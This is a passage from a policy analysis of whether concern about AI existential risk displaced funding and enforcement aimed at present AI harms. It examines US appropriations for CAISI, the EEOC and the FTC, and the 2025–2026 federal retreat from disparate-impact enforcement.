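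The policy evidence was mixed. President Biden's executive order on AI that October covered bias, fraud and privacy as well as frontier risk. At the UK's AI Safety Summit in November, however, three of the four roundtables on risks covered topics related to existential risk, and the fourth covered democracy, human rights and fairness. The organisers said existing international processes and national governments could best address present harms. The analyst counted this choice of topics as some evidence of crowding out, but it doesn't show that those other processes lost attention or resources.

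The analyst studied searches using Google data from January 2022 onwards and a simple causal model. The model assumes that general interest in AI affects searches for both existential risk and present harms, and that nothing else affects both. The middle columns below show how, under these assumptions, other searches would change if searches for existential risk rose by one standard deviation, a measure of how much a series typically varies. The last column shows how much searches actually rose after the extinction coverage of spring 2023, compared with the months between ChatGPT's release and that coverage.

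| Search topic | Estimated effect | 95% interval | Actual change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic bias | +0.2 | −0.03 to +0.39 | +0.5 |
| AI ethics | −0.1 | −0.24 to −0.02 | +1.0 |
| Copyright | −0.3 | −0.44 to −0.10 | +1.3 |
| Algorithmic Justice League | +0.3 | +0.06 to +0.49 | +0.3 |

The estimate for algorithmic bias is positive, but its interval includes zero. The copyright result is the clearest sign of distraction, although people search for copyright for many reasons unrelated to AI. The analyst treated copyright as the one possible exception among present harms, but the interval for "AI ethics" also lies entirely below zero. Searches for all four topics rose. In the model, copyright searches would have risen further without the interest in extinction.

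Those estimates assume that no outside event affects both kinds of search, which the analyst admitted was false. A Senate hearing that covered both extinction and bias, for example, would raise both, and one increase would appear in the model as an effect of the other. The analyst called this evidence weak, and thought that only the five strands of evidence together gave some reason to doubt that attention to existential risk had so far reduced attention or resources for present harms.

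The Ford Foundation increased its annual funding for two groups concerned with present harms. In 2021 it gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years. In August 2023, after the extinction statement, it gave the group $1.33 million over three years, about four times as much per year. Its support for the Distributed AI Research Institute went from $1 million over three years to $1.1 million over two. That November, ten American foundations announced more than $200 million for work on current harms, without giving a timetable.

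These grants make a sudden collapse in funding implausible, but foundations can take months to decide on a grant, so a slower shift might not have appeared by the end of 2023. Even a longer record of growth would show only that this group of donors had not withdrawn its support. Ford and Open Philanthropy have separate budgets, so one cause would displace the other only if a donor moved actual or planned grants from one to the other. A foundation's grant to a campaign group also does not pay for investigators at the EEOC.

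Attention to extinction has since grown far above its 2023 and 2024 levels. Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* that Coxon's resignation post passed 100 million views within days. A similar post by Jan Leike, who left OpenAI in May 2024, had drawn 6.1 million views, and one by Mrinank Sharma, who left Anthropic in February 2026, drew about 1 million in its first two days.

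Lichtenberg suggested that anger over data centres had made people more receptive to a warning about AI's future. In a recent Reuters/Ipsos poll, 77 per cent of respondents were worried about higher electricity rates, and 64 per cent did not think building data centres rapidly was a good thing. If so, concern about a present harm helped the warning spread, and the two issues supported each other rather than competing. But Lichtenberg also described a second possibility, a cascade in which a claim seems more plausible simply because people keep hearing it. Neither the view counts nor the polls measure interest in discrimination or fraud, so they can't show whether that interest rose or fell.

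### Why public concern is a poor guide to budgets

Hoes and Gilardi's experiments give no good reason to expect extinction warnings to make voters stop caring about biased hiring tools. This weakens one version of the displacement claim, in which politicians can neglect such problems with little political risk because voters have lost interest. However, most decisions about money, staff and legislative time do not follow public concern so directly.

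Voters can worry about both present harms and frontier risks, but a finance ministry with only £10 million to spare, or a committee chair with one free week, has to choose between them. The experiments didn't include such officials, and a survey of the public wouldn't measure their decisions.

The frontier-risk movement also spent years trying to persuade elites before it turned to the public. The Philadelphia Inquirer described how donors' money created a supply of people who found jobs in AI companies, universities, think tanks and the federal government. ControlAI and others began sponsoring popular online videos only later. During those earlier years, frontier risk could have taken officials' attention away from present harms while most voters had no opinion on the matter.

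*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people attribute human qualities to AI, draws the same distinction. It treats Hoes and Gilardi's findings as evidence against distraction in individuals, but leaves open whether institutions' agendas, funding and expertise are affected. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential approaches to AI governance can make documented harms less visible.

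A surge of public concern doesn't prove that resources have moved either. Lichtenberg reported that within about two days of Coxon's post, Senator Ted Cruz had called the risk "scary as hell" and a former UK Treasury minister had called for a treaty on superintelligence. Senator Bernie Sanders was working on a bill to pause AI development. Statements like these take almost no staff or legislative time. A bill does need committee time, but only the legislative record can show whether a discrimination bill had to wait as a result.

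## Do US AI testing and civil-rights enforcement share a budget?

CAISI and the EEOC share an appropriations bill, so Congress could in principle pay for tests of AI models by cutting the agency that enforces job discrimination law. The same bill funds the Justice Department, which also brings civil-rights cases. Two other agencies that deal with present harms have different funding sources. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which acts against fraud and misuse of personal data, gets its money from a different bill and partly from fees. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which enforces consumer law against lenders, gets its money from the Federal Reserve. If funding for AI testing reduces funding for enforcement, the cuts should appear first at the EEOC.

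### Which bill pays for which agency

Congress splits its yearly spending decisions among twelve regular bills, and a pair of subcommittees, one in each chamber, writes each bill. According to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027*, one of these bills funds the Commerce Department (and so NIST and CAISI), the Justice Department, NASA, the National Science Foundation and several small bodies, including the EEOC and the Commission on Civil Rights.

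The FTC answers to the subcommittees on Financial Services and General Government. It requested $426.7 million in its *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Justification*. It expected $286.3 million to come from fees that companies pay when they report large mergers and $18 million from Do Not Call registry fees, leaving $122.4 million for general revenue to cover. Congress still sets the total, and the fees only reduce what taxpayers contribute. The agency expected merger fees to fall by $24.3 million, so it asked for $25.3 million more from general revenue.

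The CFPB is funded outside the yearly appropriations process. Under the 2010 law that created it, its director can draw money from the Federal Reserve up to a yearly limit. In July 2025 Congress lowered that limit from 12 to 6.5 per cent of the Federal Reserve's 2009 operating expenses, adjusted for inflation, which cut the most that the bureau can draw by nearly half. It did this in a tax and spending law, separate from the yearly appropriations, so the money could not simply have passed to CAISI.

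### How a ceiling creates a trade-off

Each chamber's Appropriations Committee divides the year's total among its twelve subcommittees, and members can object to a bill that exceeds its subcommittee's share. Another $10 million for the EEOC must therefore usually come from elsewhere in the Commerce, Justice and Science bill, which also funds NIST, the FBI and NASA. A different subcommittee funds the FTC, so CAISI could gain at the FTC's expense only if the full committee moved part of that subcommittee's share to the Commerce, Justice and Science subcommittee.

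Congress chooses the spending ceiling, and the House and Senate committees have used different ones. The House Appropriations Committee's *Fiscal Year 2027 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill* puts the House total at $77.34 billion, which is $670 million less than in 2026. The Senate committee worked with $81.06 billion for the same group of agencies. The $3.7 billion gap is more than 130 times the White House's request for CAISI. The two chambers have to agree on one total before they can pass a final bill, and meeting halfway would matter far more to the EEOC than anything that happens to CAISI.

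Once a bill becomes law, agencies have much less freedom to move money than Congress had. According to the House Appropriations Committee's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027* (2026), the report that accompanies the House bill, an agency moving money between programmes must write to the subcommittees at least 30 days before it adds more than $500,000 or 5 per cent to a programme, whichever is less, or cuts one by 5 per cent. If NIST wanted to take several million dollars from its other laboratories to enlarge CAISI, it would have to send such a letter, which would be good evidence of displacement inside NIST. But NIST cannot use this procedure to take money from the EEOC, which has its own appropriation.

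### The budgets from 2025 to 2027

The US fiscal year is numbered by the year in which it ends, so fiscal year 2027 began on October 1, 2026. The figures below come from the FTC's and the House committee's documents, the EEOC's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Justification* (2026), and *NIST Budget Update*, a June presentation by Gates and Szakal (2026). Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations* is the source for Congress's instruction on CAISI.

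| Millions of dollars | 2025 | 2026 | 2027, White House request | 2027, House bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | – | up to 10 (Congress) or 11.0 (NIST) | 28.0 | no separate sum |
| NIST laboratories, including CAISI | 857.2 | 843.9 | 729.2 | 725.4 |
| EEOC | 455.0 | 435.4 | 455.5 | 379.5 |
| FTC | 425.7 | 383.6 | 426.7 | in another bill |

Congress and NIST give different 2026 figures for CAISI's budget. In the explanatory statement for the 2026 law, Congress told NIST to spend at least $55 million on AI research and measurement, with up to $10 million for work through CAISI. NIST's budget office uses $11 million as CAISI's starting point, which makes the requested increase $17 million. Measured from Congress's $10 million maximum, the increase would be $18 million.

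The two 2027 columns also come from different institutions with different aims. The White House wanted CAISI to grow and asked for an even larger increase for the EEOC, $20.1 million, partly to fill vacancies in enforcement and litigation. The House committee then proposed to cut the EEOC by $55.9 million, or 12.8 per cent. Bloomberg Law's *House Republicans Propose $55 Million Funding Cut for EEOC* (2026) reported that the agency's staffing was already at a historic low.

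The president's plan would expand both CAISI and the EEOC. House Republicans' plan, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Act, 2027* (2026), would shrink the EEOC, but it has no line for CAISI and gives NIST's research account a lump sum of $1 billion. Comparing CAISI's requested gain with the EEOC's proposed loss would therefore mix figures from two different plans.

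### Who would pay for a larger CAISI?

If Congress gave CAISI the full $17 million and kept the House ceiling, the increase would take up about 0.02 per cent of the bill. If Congress cut every other programme in proportion to its size to pay for it, the EEOC would lose a little under $100,000, which is less than one of its employees costs per year.

The worst case for the present-harm agenda is that the whole $17 million came from the EEOC. Even then, it would account for only 30 per cent of the cut that the House committee proposed, leaving $38.9 million unexplained.

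The House bill contains much bigger increases elsewhere. The committee proposed an extra $781 million for the FBI, 14 times the EEOC's loss, and an extra $760 million for holding federal prisoners. In its report, the committee explained that the limited increases were for key national interests such as fighting fentanyl and countering China, and that it wanted to scale back "unsustainable spending levels" and cut what it called "social justice initiatives". It also proposed halving the Legal Services Corporation, which funds legal aid for poor people, and cutting the National Science Foundation by a fifth and the Marine Mammal Commission by almost two-thirds. None of these bodies competes with CAISI in particular. A general preference for law enforcement over science, legal aid and civil rights fits these proposals better than a preference for testing AI models.

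The House bill would raise funding for the Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls, from $235 million to $450 million. Those controls cover advanced AI chips, and some supporters defend them as a way to keep dangerous capabilities out of hostile hands. But the bureau also controls many other technologies, and the House committee justified the money as support for the president's export control strategy, so it would be a stretch to count the whole bureau as part of the frontier-risk agenda. Doing so would make that agenda's gain nearly four times the EEOC's loss. Still, the bureau is a better place than CAISI to look for an AI-related programme large enough to compete with the EEOC.

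CAISI's growth would most directly affect other programmes inside NIST. The White House requested $729.2 million for NIST's laboratories, $114.7 million less than in 2026, and that sum includes a larger budget for CAISI. Funding for everything except CAISI would fall from $832.9 million to $701.2 million, a loss of $131.7 million or 16 per cent. CAISI's $17 million increase would account for about 13 per cent of that loss, and the White House's $114.7 million cut to the whole account would explain the rest.

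The NIST budget proposal comes closer to displacement than anything involving the EEOC, because a single document would increase CAISI's funding and cut other programmes that draw on the same account. But the programmes facing cuts are not mainly about present harms from AI. Gates and Szakal wrote that NIST would plan to protect AI, quantum science, biotechnology, communications, cybersecurity and privacy, and measurement services, so the cuts would fall on other work. They also listed the AI increase as $17 million, the same as CAISI's, which implies that funding for NIST's other AI research would stay level.

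The House committee's version raised NIST's research account above the request. It would still leave the laboratories with even less, $725.4 million, because $274.6 million would go to research projects that individual members of Congress asked for, usually at institutions in their own districts. NIST can't transfer that money to anything else. That is 16 times CAISI's requested increase and almost five times the proposed cut to the EEOC. Like rural broadband in the invented department, members' projects can reduce the money available for both agendas while critics compare the two with each other.

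### Support for CAISI's increase

In January 2026, before the request, White House science and technology director Michael Kratsios told a House hearing that CAISI could "certainly benefit from more resources" (FedScoop, 2026). The House Science Committee later approved a bill to write CAISI into law (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026). The bill would authorize funding but not provide it.

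Groups from both sides of the AI debate have also lobbied for the money. In April 2026, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation and 25 other signatories sent a letter to House appropriators (ARI, 2026). The others included the Center for AI Safety's political arm, which is concerned with extreme risks, and the consumer and digital-rights groups Public Knowledge and New America's Open Technology Institute. Workday, the company defending the age discrimination lawsuit over its hiring software, also signed.

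The signatories asked for more money for NIST and CAISI and praised NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide for managing many kinds of AI risk. They did not mention the EEOC or name any programme to cut. That is normal for a lobbying letter, but the subcommittee that received it had to fit all such requests under one spending limit. The letter shows that some present-harm groups see NIST's budget as serving them too, but not whether they would accept cuts to the EEOC in exchange, because nobody asked them to choose.

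### The cuts that Congress has already made

The 2026 law is a better test than the 2027 proposals because it took effect, and at first sight it supports the critics. Congress set aside up to $10 million to expand AI work through CAISI and, in the same law, cut the EEOC's budget by $19.6 million, or 4.3 per cent. Funding for both came under the same spending ceiling.

The FTC, which did not share that ceiling, lost $42.1 million in 2026, or 9.9 per cent of its budget, more than twice the EEOC's percentage loss. The CFPB, which doesn't rely on appropriations, had its funding limit cut by nearly half the year before. If competition with CAISI had caused the EEOC's loss, agencies with separate funding should have done better, but these two did worse. The comparison makes a common cause more likely, such as the administration's and Congress's attitude to this kind of enforcement. It doesn't prove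 that CAISI cost the EEOC nothing, since each agency has its own opponents and the three do different work.

The 2026 law also included a larger competing expense, money for members' projects. Federal Budget IQ put this at more than $1.7 billion, in a bill totalling about $78 billion, level with 2025. There had been no such projects in 2025, when Congress funded the government with a year-long continuing resolution, so the money for them had to come from elsewhere within the same total. The EEOC's loss equals a little over 1 per cent of the project money.

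Funding for NIST's own laboratories fell by $13.3 million in 2026, even though its research account rose by $392 million, because $405.3 million of the account went to projects requested by members of Congress. Comparing NIST's headline budget with the EEOC's would therefore have shown a large gain for the testing side that NIST's laboratories never received.

None of this shows that anyone chose projects over discrimination enforcement. Appropriators negotiate hundreds of amounts at once and seldom explain which one was cut to fund another. But a critic who infers from the shared ceiling that CAISI's $10 million displaced discrimination enforcement has to explain why the $1.7 billion for projects did not.

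### Where the 2027 budget stands

The House Appropriations Committee approved its Commerce, Justice and Science bill by 32 votes to 28 on May 13, 2026 (House Appropriations Committee, *Committee Approves FY27 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Act*, 2026). The Senate committee published its draft six months later, on November 12. *Senate Science Funding Proposals Revealed* (McKenzie, 2026) describes the draft as the end of a long delay and reports modest increases for the National Science Foundation and NASA's science programmes, where the House committee had proposed cuts of 20 and 17 per cent.

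The Senate Appropriations Committee Republicans' summary of the draft bill, *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*, lists $1.1 billion for NIST but has no figure for CAISI or the EEOC. The House bill has $1.3 billion for NIST, but that includes $274.6 million for members' projects, so the Senate draft would not necessarily leave less for the laboratories or CAISI.

In their explanatory statement, the senators acknowledged that they had to balance "competing priorities" with limited resources, and named law enforcement, national security, economic development, scientific research and space exploration. They singled out the 2030 census as a constitutional duty that needs much more money as it approaches. The Senate summary lists $1.9 billion for the Census Bureau, about $400 million more than in 2026. This increase recurs every ten years regardless of Congress's views on AI,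 and it falls under the same ceiling as funding for CAISI and the EEOC.

Congress had not finished its annual spending bills when the fiscal year began. ABC News' *House passes funding bill, avoiding shutdown ahead of midterm elections* (2026) reported on September 1 that the House had passed a continuing resolution to fund the government until December 11. On December 8 the House Appropriations Committee proposed another. According to its *Committee Releases Bipartisan Measure to Keep Government Open* (2026), the new measure has full-year funding for only two of the twelve bills, which cover Congress itself and military construction and veterans. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to the Senate Amendment to H.R. 1520* (2026) would extend temporary funding for the others to March 19, 2027, almost halfway through the fiscal year.

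A continuing resolution generally keeps programmes at the previous year's rate, apart from listed exceptions. On that basis, under the December proposal the EEOC would keep spending at a rate of $435.4 million a year and the FTC at $383.6 million, while CAISI would stay near $10 million or $11 million. Neither CAISI's proposed increase nor the EEOC's proposed cut has happened. If the December proposal passes, the decision on both will fall to the next Congress, where the House and Senate bills would have to start again.

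### How much of this money is for AI?

All the enforcement totals above overstate what these agencies spend on AI, probably by a very wide margin. The EEOC's budget breaks down spending by activity, such as investigations, mediation, litigation and outreach, but not by the technology an employer used. In 2025 it spent $236.1 million investigating and resolving complaints against private employers and closed 90,743 of them, an average of about $2,600 each. A case about a vendor's screening software, with data on thousands of applicants, would presumably cost far more. The only heading about AI in the agency's 2027 budget document, "AI Development", is in the chapter on its own information technology.

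The Justice Department's budget is even less informative, because its Civil Rights Division shares an account for general legal work with other divisions that bring cases. The House committee proposed raising that account by $115 million, or 12.8 per cent, but it also supported a new section of the Civil Rights Division devoted to gun rights. The increase may therefore not help people rejected by an algorithm.

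The FTC provides slightly more detail. It planned to spend $213.7 million, about half of its 2027 budget, on consumer protection, including $17.8 million for privacy and identity protection. The $17.8 million covers many matters that don't involve AI, and some of the agency's AI work falls outside it. Under the Take It Down Act, the FTC is building a system for reporting websites that fail to remove intimate images published without consent, including deepfakes. Fraud cases can also involve AI.

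The $28 million requested for CAISI is larger than the FTC's privacy budget, but the two sums come from different bills, and neither precisely measures spending on frontier risks or present harms. NIST said it would use CAISI's increase partly to test AI systems for cybersecurity, chemical and biological threats, and partly to study Chinese models and promote the worldwide adoption of American AI.

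The clearest AI-specific figure in these budgets is Congress's instruction that NIST spend at least $55 million on AI in 2026. Up to $10 million of that could go to CAISI, which left at least $45 million for other AI research and measurement, some of which can help people who audit hiring or lending tools. If Congress repeated the $55 million for 2027, gave CAISI $28 million of it and NIST spent only the minimum, $27 million would remain for that other work. The White House's request does not imply such a cut, but the explanatory statement for the final 2027 bill could allow one without changing the EEOC's budget.

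## Why did US enforcement against AI discrimination shrink?

Budget cuts explain only part of the decline, because federal agencies began dropping discrimination cases before Congress reduced the EEOC's 2026 budget. On April 23, 2025, President Trump signed *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy* (Federal Register, 2025), an executive order directing every agency to "deprioritize" enforcement of disparate-impact laws. The order does not mention AI, but most claims about biased algorithms depend on disparate impact, so people who bring them lost federal support.

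### Why algorithm cases rely on disparate impact

Most screening software learns whatever patterns it finds in past decisions, rather than applying an explicit cut-off like the one iTutorGroup allegedly used. In *Disparate Impact as Uniquely Relevant in the Age of AI*, the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights gives the example of a recruiting tool that Amazon trained on ten years of résumés from a mostly male workforce. The tool learned to mark down women's résumés.

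Applicants who suspect this kind of bias would struggle to prove intent, as happened in the Workday lawsuit. In July 2024 the judge dismissed the intentional discrimination claim, finding too little sign of intent, but let the disparate-impact claims proceed. Three months earlier the EEOC had urged the court to treat Workday as an employment agency, which would bring it under federal job discrimination law, according to Bloomberg Law's *Trump's Disparate Impact Blow Makes AI Bias Claims Even Tougher* (2025).

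A software design error can become a civil rights claim. Mary Louis, a Black woman who had paid her rent on time for 16 years, was turned down for a flat after SafeRent's tenant-screening software scored her application. She had a housing voucher, and the local authority pays about 73 per cent of a typical voucher holder's rent, but the software did not properly account for vouchers. Black and Hispanic people hold a disproportionate share of vouchers, so the error hurt them more. The Justice Department supported Louis's claims, and the case settled for almost $2.3 million.

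Disparate-impact law also gives companies a reason to look for a fairer model. Developers can often build several models that predict about equally well but differ in how they treat groups. Upstart, an online lender, let an independent monitor examine its lending model after civil rights groups complained. The monitor found no proxies for race, but the model approved Black applicants less often, and changes to it could narrow the gap. Upstart declined to make the changes because they would reduce the model's accuracy. The monitor thought that the loss was too small to matter in practice and that a court would require the changes.

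Federal agencies had never brought many of these cases, so the retreat stopped work that had barely started. Bloomberg Law described enforcement against AI-based job discrimination as "already scarce" in March 2025, a month before the order.

### From the executive order to the FTC's statement

The order gave the EEOC and the Justice Department 45 days to review their pending disparate-impact investigations and lawsuits. The agencies that police lending and housing, including the CFPB and the FTC, had the same deadline. All agencies had 90 days to review existing consent judgments and permanent injunctions.

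The EEOC took guidance on AI and hiring off its website in the first weeks of the administration. On September 15, 2025, it told its field offices in a memo to close disparate-impact charges, the formal complaints that workers file with the agency, by the end of the month. Bloomberg Law's *EEOC to Close Workers' Disparate Impact Job Bias Charges* (2025) reported that the memo covered charges based solely on unintentional discrimination, with limited exceptions. Staff were to send "right to sue" letters by October 31. After receiving a letter, a worker has 90 days to go to court, but without the help of the agency's investigators.

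The EEOC also lost much of its statistical expertise. Seyfarth reports that the agency eliminated the jobs of many in-house statisticians and labour economists, who are critical to claims of unintentional discrimination by AI. In a letter to Congress dated the same day as the memo, the agency said it would dissolve its data analytics office and spread the work among other offices. It also said the reorganisation would not reduce staff, according to Bloomberg Law's *EEOC Plans Office Reorganization in Latest Trump-Era Shift*.

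Other agencies changed their rules. In December 2025 the Justice Department removed disparate impact from its regulations for organisations that receive federal funds, without asking for public comment. The CFPB asked for comment before rewriting its rule on the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, the 1974 law against discrimination in lending. It received about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed, and adopted the rule as proposed, according to Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul*. Since July 21, 2026, the rule has stated that the act does not allow disparate-impact claims.

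The most far-reaching legal argument came on June 9, 2026, when the Justice Department's legal advisers told the EEOC that its guidelines on disparate impact were unconstitutional. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) concerns the section of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 that covers employment. It would make cases harder to win at each of the three stages:

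| Stage of a case | Under the statute | As the Office of Legal Counsel reads it |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants show harm | A particular practice causes a disparity | They must rule out other causes, such as the employer's other practices, from the start of the case |
| Employer justifies the practice | It is job-related and consistent with business necessity | It rationally serves a valid business purpose, and the law presumes that it is job-related |
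| Applicants offer an alternative | The employer refuses an alternative with less impact | They need specific evidence that the alternative is available and equally effective |

If a company's software rejected women more often than men, the EEOC's 1978 guidelines would require the company to validate the software or face a finding of discrimination. Under the new reading, a court would start by presuming that the software measures something relevant to the job. The applicants would have to separate the software's effect from that of the job advertisement, the interviews and the rest of the hiring process, usually without having seen how the software works.

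The Justice Department's opinion does not change the statute. Private plaintiffs can still sue, as National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) notes, and courts can reject the department's reasoning. But the EEOC has since backed the opinion, and it has proposed rescinding the 1978 guidelines, according to Constangy's *Beyond the Uniform Guidelines*.

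The FTC followed on August 7, 2026. In its *Federal Trade Commission Policy Statement Regarding Disparate-Impact Claims and "Unfair Discrimination" Claims*, it promised not to pursue disparate-impact claims in any context. It also dropped the Biden-era idea that discrimination could count as an "unfair" practice under its general consumer protection law. The vote was 2–0. American Banker's *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* reported that Trump had fired the two Democratic commissioners in March 2025 and that the Supreme Court upheld his power to do so in June 2026. The FTC also stopped monitoring compliance with parts of three earlier settlements involving car dealers.

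### The legal dispute

The administration's main objection is that disparate-impact law causes the discrimination it is supposed to prevent, because an employer who fears a lawsuit over unequal results may choose people by race to even them out. The Office of Legal Counsel cites a 2009 Supreme Court case about New Haven, Connecticut. The city threw out the results of a fire department promotion exam on which white firefighters had done better than others, because it feared a disparate-impact claim. The court held that this was unlawful discrimination because the city had no strong evidence that it would have lost such a claim.

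The Office of Legal Counsel adds that nearly every job qualification affects some group more than another, so employers can never be sure they are safe from liability. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Landmark Order to Restore Equality of Opportunity* (2025) presents the change as a defence of hiring on merit. The FTC's reasons include doubts about the quality of the evidence. When a lender's records do not include race, investigators often estimate it from customers' surnames and addresses, a method that critics say has high error rates for racial minorities.

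The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights replies in *Trump's Executive Order* that the order misstates the law. Unequal results alone do not make a practice unlawful. Dropping a test that excludes people for no good reason does not require anyone to balance a workforce by race, and Title VII bans quotas. The Supreme Court also heard constitutional objections in 2015, when it upheld disparate-impact claims in housing.

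The critics have the stronger case on employment, because Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII in 1991. The credit law is less explicit. Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC under President Biden, said in 2024 that every court to consider the question had accepted disparate-impact claims under that law. The FTC's current leaders respond that those courts never applied the Supreme Court's 2015 test for whether a statute's wording allows such claims.

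### Staff and caseloads

The EEOC expected its staff to fall from 2,027 full-time equivalents in 2025 to 1,803 in 2026, a loss of 11 per cent. Its budget request for 2027 would restore 47 of the 224 full-time equivalents lost. The EEOC does not expect its workload to shrink in the meantime.

| Fiscal year | Full-time equivalents | Charges received | Charges resolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | – | 88,531 | 87,219 |
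| 2025 | 2,027 | 88,201 | 90,743 |
| 2026 (estimate) | 1,803 | 88,201 | 93,468 |
| 2027 (request) | 1,850 | 88,201 | 100,005 |

On these figures, the agency would resolve about 54 charges per full-time equivalent in 2027, up from 45 in 2025. Better technology might explain some of the increase. But an agency under pressure to close cases quickly has little reason to spend months investigating a vendor's software. In these totals, a case closed without investigation also counts the same as a settlement.

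The EEOC filed 94 lawsuits in fiscal year 2025 and 97 in 2026, which the Workplace Class Action Blog ranks among the lowest totals of the past decade. For most of 2025 the commission lacked a quorum, the minimum number of members it needs to approve larger or unusual cases. It regained one that autumn, so the lack of a quorum does not explain why it filed almost as few lawsuits in 2026.

The EEOC still takes on large cases, but its priorities have changed. Its "systemic" programme, which handles discrimination that affects a whole company or industry, resolved 444 investigations in 2025, a fifth more than the year before. The agency now prioritises cases about diversity programmes that it considers unlawful, antisemitism and anti-Christian bias, and employers who prefer foreign workers to Americans. Its largest recent settlement was $21 million from Columbia University over the harassment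 of Jewish employees.

These priorities need some of the same resources as an AI case. The EEOC told Congress that lawsuits over diversity programmes will often require expert witnesses and large datasets on whom employers selected. Investigating whether a hiring algorithm rejects too many women would require much the same. If the agency has only enough analysts for one of the two, its stated priorities favour the diversity lawsuits.

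The CFPB planned far deeper cuts. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined the bureau's actions between February and August 2025. Its report, *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2026), found that the bureau issued stop-work orders, closed examinations of financial companies, and terminated employees, contracts and enforcement cases. Banking Dive reported that the GAO found the employee terminations amounted to 88 per cent of the staff. According to PYMNTS, the GAO also found that the bureau had dismissed 17 of its 34 active enforcement actions.

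Most of the layoffs had not taken effect when the GAO reported, because employees' unions had challenged them in court. A federal appeals court agreed in December 2025 to rehear the case before its full bench. The CFPB refused to meet the auditors, citing the litigation. It later called their report inaccurate and biased, but the GAO says the CFPB never identified a fact that needed correcting.

The bureau's chief legal officer said that, in response to executive orders, it was looking for ways to carry out its legal duties as a smaller, more efficient operation. But Trump and Russell Vought, the bureau's acting director, have both said they want to close it, the ABA Banking Journal (2026) reported. If the bureau closed, lending algorithms would be a small part of what it stopped supervising.

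### What enforcement continues

Federal agencies can still act against AI products on other grounds. The FTC says it will bring cases over intentional discrimination in lending, and it continues to police false advertising. In 2025 it took action against Workado for exaggerating how accurately its software could detect AI-written text. That September it ordered several companies, including Meta and OpenAI, to explain how they assess the effects of companion chatbots on children.

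The FTC can still act against some biased products if their advertising is deceptive. In 2024 the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) asked the FTC to investigate Aon, a consulting company that described its personality tests for job applicants as "bias free". The ACLU alleged that the tests screened out autistic people and people with mental health disabilities, and that the advertising was therefore deceptive. That argument remains available, but the ACLU's second argument, that failing to check for discriminatory harm is itself unfair, has little chance under the FTC's new policy. The FTC would therefore find it harder to pursue a company that makes no promises about bias.

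The FTC may also use the law on deception against attempts to reduce bias. In July 2026 it proposed treating AI outputs with "ideologically motivated distortions" as deceptive. The campaign group Free Press warns in *The FTC Has Joined the Trump Administration's War on Racial Justice* that the proposal could threaten developers who correct their models for bias.

State governments have taken over a little of the work. In July 2025 the Massachusetts attorney general reached a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest, a student lender, over AI that was allegedly more likely to refuse Black and Hispanic borrowers or offer them worse terms. The state relied on disparate impact under state law and the federal credit act, and Earnest agreed to test its models. American Banker reported that California, Illinois, New Jersey and New York have written disparate impact into their own laws.

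One settlement does not replace a federal programme, and the states face some of the same pressures as federal agencies. State and local agencies resolved 40,923 job discrimination charges in 2025, partly with $30 million from the EEOC's budget. The White House budget office has proposed restricting federal funds for work based on disparate impact, according to the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *At Trump's Direction, Federal Agencies Are Abandoning Discrimination Cases*. The April 2025 order also directed the attorney general to look for grounds to challenge state laws on disparate impact, and a December order created a task force to sue over state AI laws.

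The rest falls to private lawyers, who need funding and a client willing to be named in public. The University of Wisconsin–Madison's summary describes a former Amazon delivery driver who argued that strict route quotas and surveillance were harder on women. The EEOC stopped investigating her complaint. Nobody has published how many such cases the agencies have dropped, or how many of those involved AI.

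### CAISI's losses

CAISI, the main US institution for frontier-risk work, also had a difficult two years, which suggests that frontier-risk work did not gain from the retreat. In early 2025 the administration dismissed probationary employees, who are generally in their first year or two in a job, across much of the government. NIST, which houses CAISI, and the CFPB both lost some staff this way. At the CFPB, the dismissals led to lawsuits that the GAO lists in its report.

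CAISI then went through two directors in four months. Collin Burns, an AI researcher formerly at Anthropic, lost the post in April 2026 after four days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. The director of NIST took over as acting head, and a Commerce Department official told Axios that Fall's appointment was always meant to be temporary (*Trump AI security agency head resigns*).

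Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee that studies competition with China, gave a less reassuring account in a letter of August 13 (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, 2026). He cited news reports that the White House had forced out both men and had blocked CAISI from publishing some of its assessments. He also complained that CAISI no longer published findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models. Khanna was demanding answers from a political opponent, and his account of Fall's departure conflicts with the department's.

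CAISI kept working during this period, publishing its assessment of Kimi K3 with UK AISI three days after Axios reported Fall's resignation. But the administration's removal of a director of this testing body after four days suggests that it was not sacrificing everything else to frontier risk.

### Did frontier-risk work cause the retreat?

The timing does not fit the theory that frontier-risk work displaced discrimination enforcement. Trump signed the order in April 2025, and the EEOC's deadline for closing disparate-impact charges was September 30, the last day of the fiscal year. The $10 million that Congress allowed for CAISI was for the following fiscal year, and the White House did not ask for a larger CAISI budget until 2026. An agency might cut one programme because it expects another to grow, but in the spring of 2025 CAISI's parent agency was dismissing staff.

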